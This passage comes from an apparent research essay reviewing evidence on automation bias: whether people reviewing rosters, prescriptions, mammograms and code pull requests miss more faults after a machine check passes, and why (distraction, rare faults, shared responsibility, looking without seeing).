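Some experiments on the same kind of software have found no harm. Jessie Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read the mammograms of 150 women, 75 of whom had cancer, with and without AI. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) reports that overall accuracy was higher with the AI, and that there was no evidence of a difference in average sensitivity, specificity or reading time. With the AI, the radiologists spent more time looking at areas that contained a lesion.

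These results average over all cases, so they are compatible with the table. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers find 40% of those missed cancers instead of the 70% they would have found alone. Their overall sensitivity falls by only 3 percentage points. A drop that small would be hard to detect with a dozen readers, and a small improvement on the other 90% of cancers would cancel it out.

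The best evidence from real clinics comes from the Swedish MASAI trial. As Sánchez describes it, the trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two people read each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard screening. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which include those that screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the results are consistent with an increase of up to 18%.

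For a hospital deciding whether to buy the software, the MASAI result matters far more than an experiment with ten readers and 14 selected cancers. People may well miss more of the cancers that the AI misses and still let fewer through in total. But somebody deciding what a signature is worth needs the detection rate on faults the machine did not flag, rather than the total, because after a sound check those are the only faults the signer is looking for.

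Gommers also thought that a low AI score reassured the radiologists and let them read clearly normal cases faster. The measurements of reading time and gaze support this only weakly. AuntMinnie reports that readers in Taib's experiment spent a median of 25 seconds on images with no marks and 34 seconds on images with four or more. But readers have to inspect each mark, and images with many marks probably contain more to look at, so the difference doesn't show that they hurried over unmarked images.

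A better comparison uses the same images with and without the AI. On the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' eyes settled on a point 0.47 times per second without the AI and 0.44 times with it, a fall of about 6%. The detection rate for these cancers fell by nearly half. Fixations also became slightly shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, though Taib and colleagues report these durations for images with false marks, while AuntMinnie reports them for the missed cancers. Either way, the change in eye movements seems too small to explain the drop in detection, and some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it.

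*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which measured how much of a mammogram people looked at on a first reading, before any software marks appeared. People who knew the marks would follow looked at less of the image than people who had no software. If this holds for other work, running the check after the human review wouldn't fully protect the review, because the reviewer would know the check was coming.

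### A missing alert and an explicit pass

Most of these aids showed nothing when they found no fault, whereas a formal check usually shows a message, such as a green tick or "0 errors". Bernstein's sham AI also showed a message, "Normal", and the effect appeared there too. But the study had no arm in which the AI showed nothing when it found no fault, so we can't tell whether the message made things worse.

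Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, compared two versions of cancer-detection software with 152 university volunteers who had no medical training. After some practice, each volunteer looked at 300 mammograms, 30 of which had a cancer pasted in. For half of the volunteers, the software displayed a message only on images it classed as suspicious. For the other half, it also labelled every remaining image "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely". Both versions missed ten of the 30 cancers.

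Volunteers who saw a message on every image missed more cancers overall than those who saw messages only on suspicious images. The gap between their miss rates on unflagged and flagged cancers was also wider. Patterson and Kunar had predicted this because they expected people to search more thoroughly when the software offered no recommendation than when it reported no cancer.

Part of the contrast may come from one of the two versions with occasional messages, in which the volunteers missed *more* of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones. Nobody has explained this result, and it shrinks the average gap that the explicit messages are compared with. Patterson and Kunar's experiment gives some reason to think that an explicit all-clear does more harm than silence, but it had no group without software, so it can't show that either is worse than having no software.

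### From fallible aids to sound checks

A prescribing system that gives no warning about a dangerous medicine has failed at its job, as has cancer-detection software that leaves a cancer unmarked. A sound check misses only faults that its rules don't cover, such as the two new nurses on acute medicine, so a sensible person should draw a different conclusion when it finds nothing.

Suppose one medicine list in ten is dangerous, and the alert system catches 90% of the dangerous lists with no false alarms. Of 1,000 lists, it flags 90 of the 100 dangerous ones. Only ten of the remaining 910, about 1%, are dangerous, so a doctor who sees no alert is right to think the list is probably safe. Now suppose one roster in ten puts two new nurses together on the hardest ward. The constraint check reliably enforces rest hours but has no rule about experience. If the fault is unrelated to the rules the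 check enforces, about one in ten of the rosters that pass will still have it, so a pass is no evidence about experience.

The students in Lyell's experiment were partly drawing a reasonable but false conclusion, in cases where the system failed far more often than they had been led to expect. A signer who drew the same conclusion about an error left after the check would simply be mistaken.

This could make the effect larger or smaller. Signers who keep the limits of the check in mind have no reason to relax about anything outside them. They might do better than signers with no check, since they can stop counting rest hours and spend the time on who is working where. But signers who remember only that the roster passed may relax about everything, and a sound check gives them few occasions to learn better. Alert systems sometimes visibly fail at their own task, whereas a sound check never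 gets its own rules wrong. Signers may therefore come to trust it on matters it has never examined.

Which of these happens depends on whether signers know what the check covers and can use that knowledge. Lyell and colleagues didn't tell their students which kinds of error the system looked for, so the students couldn't have worked out what a missing alert meant. The signer of a formally checked output can read the specification, but Siu's participants could read theirs too and often missed what it allowed. A signer who can't tell what the specification leaves out is in much the same position as the students.

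The spell-checker experiment comes closest to the case of a sound check. One of its unflagged errors was "role-out" for "roll-out". A spell-checker that looks words up in a dictionary would not flag "role", because "role" is a word. If the rule is "every word must be in the dictionary", the check worked perfectly and the fault is a residual error. The strong readers must have known the difference between the two words, yet they missed more unflagged errors of this kind with the checker on than with it off. This suggests that knowing the subject doesn't keep people from assuming that a pass covers errors outside the check's rules. The evidence is weak, because Word also checked grammar and usage, and users couldn't know which wrong words it was supposed to catch.

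The findings apply best to checks that are not sound. A test suite closely resembles the prescribing system because it can miss the faults it is meant to reveal, so the next thing to examine is what code reviewers do when the tests pass. For program verifiers and proof checkers, the experiments support a weaker claim. When a machine that trained people trust has not flagged a fault, they often miss it even though they could have found it.

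Every list in the prescribing experiment contained an error, and half of Bernstein's X-rays showed cancer, but a signer may approve hundreds of sound outputs for each bad one. People miss more targets when targets are rare, so detection rates in real sign-off could be lower than any in the table, whether or not a machine has passed the work first.

None of these experiments directly tests the case where the check is sound, the signer can read the specification, and the fault lies outside it. Such a test would not be hard to run. Ward managers could review a set of rosters, a few of which put the newest nurses together on the hardest ward, which no rule forbids. One group would see the list of rules and a message that the roster satisfies all of them. A second group would see the same list and be told that a colleague will check those rules later, so they don't need to. A third would have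 to check everything. Comparing the first and third groups would show whether the hospital gains or loses by running the check first. Comparing the first and second would isolate the effect of the message, because neither group has to check the rules but only the first has been told that the roster passed.

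## What do code reviewers do when the tests pass?

Code review is a common case of a person signing off work that a machine has already checked. On GitHub, the most widely used site for shared code, a programmer proposes a change by opening a *pull request*, which lists the lines that the change would add or remove. A *continuous integration* (CI) service then builds the program with the change, runs the project's tests and often runs analysers that look for common mistakes. If everything passes, a green tick appears on the pull request. A reviewer reads the change, comments on anything that looks wrong and approves it, and somebody merges it into the main program. Some projects require this approval, and others let authors merge their own work.

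Suppose an online shop wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but the new code grants it only above £50. The tests try only orders of £20 and £80, so they pass, but a customer who spends exactly £50 will still pay for delivery. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the code with the request, or by noticing that the tests skip £50. The tests serve as the specification here, and they often arrive in the same pull request as the code, so the reviewer can read both. If an AI system misread the request and also wrote the tests, it might even have added one requiring a delivery charge on a £50 order.

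### What reviewers say would satisfy them

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners from 31 countries. More than three quarters had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Respondents answered most questions twice, once about changes written by people and once about changes written mainly by AI.

Respondents could select any number of methods they use to verify complicated logic. For human-written changes, 52.6% said they trust the author's reasoning. For AI-written changes, 15.0% said they trust the output if the tests pass, and 50.9% said they scrutinize the code more strictly than they would human-written code.

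These answers can't show that reviewers give passing tests much less weight when an AI wrote the code. The option about human authors concerns a colleague's reasoning and doesn't mention tests, so a reviewer who gave passing tests the same weight in both cases, and who also trusted their colleagues, would produce the same gap. The option about stricter scrutiny appeared only in the AI version of the question, so there is no figure for human-written code to compare it with, and seeing it on the list may have prompted some people to choose it.

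A better comparison comes from a question about what most often convinces reviewers that they have verified a change enough to approve it. Reviewers had to choose one answer, and the options about tests and about their own reasoning were worded the same in both versions.

| What most often settles it | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
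| The reviewer can reason through all the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| An explanation from the author, or from the person who prompted the AI | 15.9% | 8.8% |

Tests were the most common reason to approve human-written code. Judging whether tests are good enough takes more than seeing them pass, because the reviewer has to know which behaviour is risky and whether the tests exercise it. Tests at £20 and £80 wouldn't be good enough. Still, about two in five reviewers say good enough tests are all they need to approve human-written code, while only about one in four say so when an AI wrote it.

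A larger share of reviewers run or inspect tests to verify complicated logic in AI-written changes (65.0%) than in human-written ones (52.1%). A smaller share said they simulate the code in their heads when it is AI-written (46.2%, against 56.4%), which is surprising because a majority said their own reasoning is what decides. Reviewers may reason about AI code by running it, or some may have described the standard they think they ought to hold.

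All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody watched the respondents review anything. When they couldn't resolve a doubt in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. Saying this in a questionnaire is easier than blocking a colleague's change on the afternoon of a release.

### What past reviews show

GitHub keeps a public record of comments, test results and approvals, so researchers can see what reviewers did. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 projects that had adopted Travis, a continuous integration service. Reviewers discussed pull requests less afterwards, and a fall in the number of updates to open pull requests didn't explain the change. *State-Of-The-Practice in Quality Assurance in Java-Based Open Source Software Development* (2023) puts the drop at about one comment per pull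 request.

Fewer comments could mean that reviewers looked less closely, or that they no longer had to point out broken builds. Research on review bots, which post automated comments on pull requests, has the same problem. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021), discussion also fell after projects adopted these bots. That may be because pull requests closed sooner, and some discussion may have taken place by email or in chat.

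*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared review comments on test files with those on production files, which contain the program itself, in 68,892 pull requests from six large projects. When a pull request changed both kinds of file, 35.9% of the production files received a comment, compared with 26.7% of the test files. In one project, the code editor VSCode, only 236 of 24,796 reviewer comments concerned test files. Tests specify what the program should do, so a reviewer who skips them leaves that specification unreviewed. Earlier research cited in the paper also found test files no less prone to defects than production files.

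Sun and colleagues then looked at what happened when each project adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's own CI service. In two projects, Pandas and Spark, the typical share of changed test files that drew comments dropped immediately. In three others, it was already at or near zero, so it had little or no room to fall. Across all six projects, they detected no shift of attention from test files to production files (*p* = 0.54). When they excluded VSCode as an outlier, the odds of a comment on a production file, relative to a test file, rose by about 39% at adoption (*p* = 0.007). In the abstract, they call this a "sharp pivot toward production code", which is too strong for a result that depends on excluding one of the six projects.

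Even in Pandas and Spark, the reason for the drop is uncertain. Projects of this size may well have run their tests through another service before, in which case the adoption date marks a change of service rather than the first time reviewers saw a passing result. A reviewer who reads a test file and finds nothing wrong also leaves no comment, so the record looks the same whether the reviewer read the file carefully or never opened it.

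### Passing and failing changes

Studies of adoption compare periods, and most pull requests in both periods may have been sound. To learn what a pass does to a reviewer, it would be more useful to compare pull requests that passed with ones that failed. Rahman and Roy (2018), in *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews*, had the data for this, with the results of about 578,000 automated builds. They concluded that passed builds encourage more review than failed ones. Their counts don't support that:

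| Result of the build | Builds | Share with review comments |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 400,747 | 41.0% |
| Failed | 94,571 | 41.3% |
| Stopped with an error | 78,991 | 34.5% |
| Cancelled | 3,984 | 34.3% |

Passed builds have the most reviews in total because most builds pass, but the share of builds with comments is nearly the same for passes and failures. The dataset also usually attaches comments to a build from the interval before it, so the build's result can't have caused them.

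Rahman and Roy dealt with the timing by looking for pull requests whose comments changed after a build. They found 8,870, and in 64% of them the preceding build had passed. But 69% of all builds passed, so this doesn't suggest that a pass attracts reviewers either. The comparison is rough, because one figure counts pull requests and the other counts builds. A pass could still make a difference, because two opposing effects could cancel out. Failing code gives reviewers more to complain about, which should raise the number of comments on it, but reviewers may be readier to spend time on code that has already passed, as Rahman and Roy suggest. And if a team's reviewers always wait for a pass before they start, the team has no reviews of failing code for comparison.

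Zampetti, Bavota and colleagues (2019) examined 64,865 pull request discussions in *A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration*. According to *Repeated Builds During Code Review* (2023), they found that projects were more likely to merge pull requests with passing builds, and other researchers found that reviewers handled passing ones faster. Both results are expected if the tests are any good, since code that fails them is worse on average. A quick approval may be the right response to a sound change, so speed alone doesn't show that a reviewer was careless.

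None of these studies isolates the effect of passing tests on how thoroughly people review. They use comments, delays and merges as proxies for thoroughness, and they compare changes that differ in quality as well as in test status. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) found only two studies of how continuous integration and review interact, one by Rahman and Roy and the other by Zampetti and colleagues.

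Researchers could get around the problem by using flaky tests, which sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the change. If reviewers saw a red cross on some sound pull requests and a green tick on similar ones more or less by chance, a difference in how they reviewed them would be much better evidence that the test result affects review. The evidence still wouldn't be perfect, because experienced reviewers learn which tests are flaky and ignore them.

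Even less is known about the faults that get through. Vasilescu and Yu found that projects on GitHub accepted more outside contributions after they adopted CI, with no observable loss of code quality. This is somewhat reassuring about the system as a whole, but reviewing could have become worse while better testing made up for it. Similarly, screening software can improve overall cancer detection even while readers miss more of the cancers it leaves unmarked.

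### When a machine has already reviewed the code

The best controlled evidence on professional reviewers involves a code review written by an AI rather than a test result. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers, 28 of them working professionals. They reviewed small programs (75 to 528 lines) in which the team had planted faults. Some faults were bugs, but most were problems such as duplicated code or misleading documentation.

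The developers reviewed code under three conditions. In one, they had no machine review. In another, they started from a GPT-4 review, which they could edit, cut or add to. In the third, they started from a review that identified every planted fault. They believed this review was also automatic, but the researchers had written it and had GPT-4 rephrase it. The analysis covers 24 reviews per condition.

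| | No machine review | GPT-4 review | Review listing every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on by all reviewers together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more issues, but the extra ones were mostly minor. On a severity scale of 1 to 3, two outside developers gave the planted faults an average of 2.2 and the additional issues GPT-4 raised an average of 1.6. GPT-4 missed a planted bug that made a number converter use base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16. Developers with and without the GPT-4 review didn't differ in time taken or confidence by more than chance could explain.

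Developers who began with a machine review commented on 371 different lines, against 484 for those without one. These counts are only indirect evidence of where people looked, since nobody tracked their eyes. Individual reviews covered a similar number of lines in each condition, but those that began with a machine review overlapped more because developers tended to comment on the places it had already marked. A team that asks two people to review each change, hoping one will catch what the other misses, therefore gains less from the second person if both start from the same machine review.

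GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers who used them finished with a median of 50%, so they seem to have added very little. People working alone found half of all the faults. If the developers using GPT-4's reviews had found half of the faults it missed, they would have reached about 71%. This shortfall is not clear evidence of the omission effect from the prescribing and mammogram experiments, because the faults that GPT-4 missed may have been harder for people too, and the sample is small. The regression estimate is compatible with GPT-4's review either halving or doubling the odds of finding a planted fault, and Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the study may be underpowered.

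A green tick also can't draw reviewers to particular lines, as a list of comments can. The closest thing in the experiment to a pass was GPT-4's review of a stopwatch program written in Python, which raised no issues. With 24 reviews spread over 12 programs, only about two people would have seen it. Every program came with some tests in all three conditions, so the experiment can't show how the tests affected the reviews.

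AI reviewers have improved a great deal since GPT-4. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested them on 1,000 open-source changes, each known to have introduced a bug. The best system, running Claude Opus 5, named the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for a model released five months earlier. It caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had found before merging, but 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The bugs that people miss therefore tend to be harder for the AI too, and a reviewer who uses it as an independent second opinion gets somewhat less help than the 71.9% figure suggests. On private company code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the rest of the system, performance fell by up to 25.5%.

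### More code to approve

AI agents can now write a change, test it and open the pull request, which people then have to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer reading or worse code, but either way they take time. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 158 of the practitioners explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, and 42 of them mentioned size, volume or overload.

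Passing tests may also be weaker evidence that anybody understands the code when AI wrote it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (spinellis.gr), Diomidis Spinellis argues that programmers who work without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully, so failure exposes a lack of understanding. Someone who reviews an AI-written change that has passed CI can approve it in the mistaken belief that they understand it. Reviewers of human-written changes could always make the same mistake, but there was normally one person who understood the change and could answer their questions. With an AI-written change, there may be no such person. The practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* seem to share the worry, since 29.3% said that unclear ownership would make them pause the review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written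 one.

Some developers admit to approving code they don't understand. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and also observed sessions with 14 developers. In the survey, 99.1% said they had accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, and 93.1% said an AI had solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain afterwards. These figures count developers who had each experience at least once, so they don't measure how often it happens.

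Developers who reported reading the code carefully also reported accepting fewer bugs. This correlation is based on self-reports, so people who like to think of themselves as careful might have given the flattering answer to both questions. But careless readers probably never learn about some of the bugs they accept, which would make the true correlation stronger than the reported one.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports from approval records that more than half of the agent-written pull requests merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual level for human-written pull requests. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who ran the agent, while 21.5% of human-written pull requests were examined only by their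 author. Agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones if the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer, and less if that developer counts as the author.

Agarwal and colleagues contrast their trend with a study by Yu and colleagues, who followed individual reviewers and found that over time they approved more agent-written changes and commented on them less. The agents may simply have improved. But even if reviewing became more perfunctory, the two findings are compatible, because Agarwal's measure records only whether a person reviewed the change at all. A project that starts requiring an approval on every pull request will immediately improve on that measure, even if its reviewers check only that the tests passed before approving.

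## Why does attention fall after a pass?

A person who approves faulty work after a pass may have been busy with another job. They may have found so few faults lately that they no longer expect one, or assumed that the check made their own search unnecessary. Or they may have read every line, including the faulty one, and noticed nothing wrong. The word "complacency" covers all four cases but explains none of them. Alberdi (2009) argues that complacency often seems the natural explanation when the real cause may be a complicated decision under uncertainty, which depends on the particular case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. The cause matters because more time would help a distracted signer, but not one who read the faulty line carefully and misjudged it.

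### Other work competes for attention

In the classic experiment on distraction, from aviation psychology, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants were supposed to catch. For some participants, the share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either high or low throughout. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

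After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so steadiness seems to have mattered, not only high reliability. In a further test, when the participants only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

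In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey used results like these to explain complacency. People have limited attention, and when several tasks compete for it, they take it away from the one a machine seems to be handling. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and found that practice alone did not eliminate it.

On this account, a ward manager who only has rosters to approve should find about as many faults after a pass as without one. A manager who approves them between phone calls should find fewer, especially if the check has worked consistently for months, as a sound check will. The comparison with pilots in a simulator is imperfect, because a malfunction can come and go while the pilot is looking elsewhere. A roster stays on the desk, so the manager's lapse would be to cut the review short.

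People who use AI agents describe something similar. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Another started the agent, did something else and came back only to inspect what it had built. A third checked the AI's work closely at first, then stopped: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

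The medical experiments fit this account badly. The students in the prescribing experiment had only prescriptions to write, and the radiologists had only images to read, yet both groups missed more faults when the machine had missed them. Lyell and colleagues acknowledge that most specialists think automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, although some experiments with a single task have found it too. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no difference, but that isn't a decisive test, because the students could go back to the list afterwards, while a pilot has to keep steering.

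Lyell and colleagues suggest another way to reconcile the results. Some machine verdicts are much harder to verify than others, and verifying a hard one may use up attention just as a competing task does. But their data don't support this, since the effect was no larger for long lists than for short ones.

### Faults become rare

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, even if no machine is involved. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

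In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff replicated the result with 20 young adults who searched for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each person judged 1,400 pictures. Only half of them could press a key to reverse their answer to the previous picture.

The results of the group without the key show what changes when targets become rare. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such decisions, treats each picture as giving the viewer some amount of evidence for a target. The viewer says "yes" if the evidence exceeds a threshold. Let *H* be the share of targets that people report, *F* the share of empty pictures in which they wrongly report one, and *z* the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

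*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Sensitivity (*d′*) measures how well people can tell targets from non-targets, and the criterion (*c*) measures how much evidence they demand before saying "yes". The table shows both measures, calculated from the group's average rates.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | *d′* | *c* | Tools missed by people who could correct their last answer |
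|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

People could distinguish tools from other objects equally well no matter how rare the tools were. But as tools became rarer, people required more evidence before reporting one, so they raised fewer false alarms and missed more tools.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern across the field. Rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) and had no detectable effect on sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, because the less precise studies found the largest effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had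 usable data.

A signer with a higher criterion would query fewer doubtful cases. In the first week, a manager might query a roster with one inexperienced nurse on a busy ward. After two hundred good rosters, the same oddity might not seem worth a phone call. The shift isn't limited to vision, as Caruso and colleagues cite older experiments in which people listening for rare sounds changed their criterion in the same way. It could therefore happen with a proof checker as well as a roster.

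Signers may shift less than laboratory volunteers, however, because they seldom get prompt feedback. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, since the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shift the other way and begin to count milder cases as targets.

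Fleck and Mitroff doubt that people overlook rare targets. Participants who could reverse their last answer initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, but only 10% after corrections. They had noticed many of the tools, but had already pressed "no" out of habit. On average they answered in under three seconds. A signer who clicks through a queue of approvals works in much the same way. An undo button might prevent some of that signer's mistakes, but it would not have helped the physicists who spent weeks on the Yang–Mills theorem.

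Radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study in which the rarity of abnormalities had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy. Later findings are mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare abnormalities, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which trained radiologists and airport security officers missed targets more often when they were rare. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about half of the cancers that breast screening misses. This estimate is a rough extrapolation from cases that researchers had chosen for another purpose.

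### Does a check make the remaining faults rarer?

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 rosters break a rule, and another ten satisfy every rule but contain a dangerous combination of nurses. Without a check, the manager has reason to refuse 110 rosters, or about one in nine. If a check catches all 100 rule violations, the manager has reason to refuse only ten of the remaining 900, or one in 90. The manager then sees far fewer faulty rosters, but the same number with dangerous combinations of nurses.

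Whether the manager now misses more of those ten depends on what people keep track of. If they form a general sense of how often something is wrong, the check will make them slower to object to anything. If they instead form a separate expectation for each kind of fault, removing the rule violations should barely change how they judge combinations of nurses.

The best evidence favours the view that people hold a separate expectation for each kind of item. It comes from about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage for many kinds of forbidden items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found an item 92% of the time if it appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of the time if it was among the very rarest. The paper behind those figures, *The ultra-rare-item effect*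 (2014), found that the detection rate rose with the logarithm of each item's own frequency, and that this relationship explained 92% of the variation between items. Players who regularly found common items still missed the very rare ones.

Becker and colleagues tested this more directly by having students search the same displays for two rare letters, T and O. They added extra displays that contained one letter more often than the other. Students became better at finding each letter in proportion to how often it appeared in the extra displays. Eye tracking in a related experiment showed that the extra displays drew people's gaze towards shapes like the common letter, but did not make them inspect more items or require less evidence. This conflicts with the meta-analysis on how rarity works, though both indicate that expectations matter.

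If signers behave like these searchers, catching rest-hour violations never kept the ward manager alert to bad combinations of nurses, so the manager loses little alertness when a check removes those violations. The rarity of the remaining errors would then explain why people are bad at finding them in general, but not why people get worse at it after a pass.

A check could still affect how long people look, because someone who rarely finds a fault may stop reading sooner and so miss more faults of every kind. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. Someone signing a specification might similarly skip the definitions on which a theorem depends.

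A difference in how often errors occurred can't explain the gap in the prescribing experiment, because every list in every condition contained exactly one error. The students didn't know the true rate, though, so their expectations about it might still have played a part.

### Someone else has already looked

A check may also make people feel less responsible for finding faults. In a 2004 article on guarding nuclear facilities, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that extra guards can reduce security if each relies on the others to stay alert. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a task in a team than they would alone.

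In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people also put in less effort when they share a task with a machine. Participants searched pictures of circuit boards for manufacturing defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a fairly reliable robot had already inspected. Both groups looked at almost the whole surface of each board, took their time and rated their effort as high, but the group working after the robot found fewer defects.

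The experiment resembles a signer's situation, since the person comes second, has a single task and knows that a machine has already checked the work. It doesn't prove that shared responsibility caused attention to fall. The participants could see that the robot was usually right, and may have concluded that few defects remained. Unlike a sound check, the robot also looked for the same defects as the person reviewing after it.

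That difference ought to make loafing less likely. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* traces loafing among human inspectors to two conditions, which are that individual contributions are hard to evaluate and that they duplicate each other. Neither has to be true for a signer, because the signature identifies one person and searching for the remaining errors doesn't repeat the check's work. Loafing should be worst where signers believe that the check covers more than it does, or where several people have to sign the same output.

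When loafing occurs behind a formal check, it does more harm than it does between two people. Suppose one careful inspector finds 80% of all defects. Two equally careful inspectors who work independently find 96% between them. Even if each slackens because of the other, the pair still finds more than one careful inspector would, as long as each finds more than about 55%. A formal check finds none of the errors that remain after it, so a signer who slackens from 80% to 55% lowers the final detection rate for those errors by the same amount.

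Experiments with pairs don't show how much people loaf. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search the same pictures reduced the low-prevalence effect in one study but not in another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists the study that found no reduction among seven attempts to improve detection of rare targets, only one of which worked. Adding a second searcher can fail to help because both people loaf or because both find the same targets difficult.

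### Looking without seeing

People can look at the evidence of an error and still miss the error, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". The circuit-board inspectors looked nearly everywhere and still found fewer defects. The mammogram readers described earlier moved their eyes only slightly differently with the AI, yet found far fewer of the cancers it had missed. In laboratory studies cited by Lyell and colleagues, some people gathered all the information they needed to show that a machine's recommendation was wrong, then followed it anyway.

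The best recent example is a programming experiment that Dissanayake and colleagues ran to follow up their interviews. In it, 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a visible failure, and sometimes code with a silent defect that had passed a set of automated checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

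In those cases, some participants ran generic checks, and some never produced a result that could have revealed the defect. Only the others had evidence of the defect in front of them, and they misread it. The experiment had no comparison condition with unchecked code, so it can't show whether the pass caused any of this. When a check visibly fails, people learn that they need to look further and where to look.

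Looking without seeing may be a less visible form of one of the other explanations. A reader's eyes can rest on a line while their mind is elsewhere, which Parasuraman and Manzey also treat as a lapse of attention. Or the reader may take in the evidence but, because a machine has found nothing, require more of it than usual before reporting a problem, which would be a change of criterion. The record of eye movements would be the same in both cases.

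The effect has limits. *EduPanel* (2026) asked experts to verify an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. The experts clearly disagreed with only 44% of the erroneous assessments. But they seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, and only about 11 of the 312 ratings at stake moved toward the AI's mistake. People who already have a view may leave a machine's verdict unchallenged without adopting it. A signer is in a worse position, because leaving the verdict unchallenged means approving it.

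If signers look at work without taking it in, an employer can't use a log of which files they opened, or for how long, to tell whether they reviewed it properly. A manager might read "5 months" and "3 months" beside the names on acute medicine and still approve the roster.

### Does expertise protect?

Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far the rarity of targets shifted their criterion for reporting one. Expertise seems to improve initial detection without preventing its decline when targets are rare. For example, an experienced radiologist who starts with higher sensitivity will usually still find more cancers than a student after both have become equally reluctant to report one.

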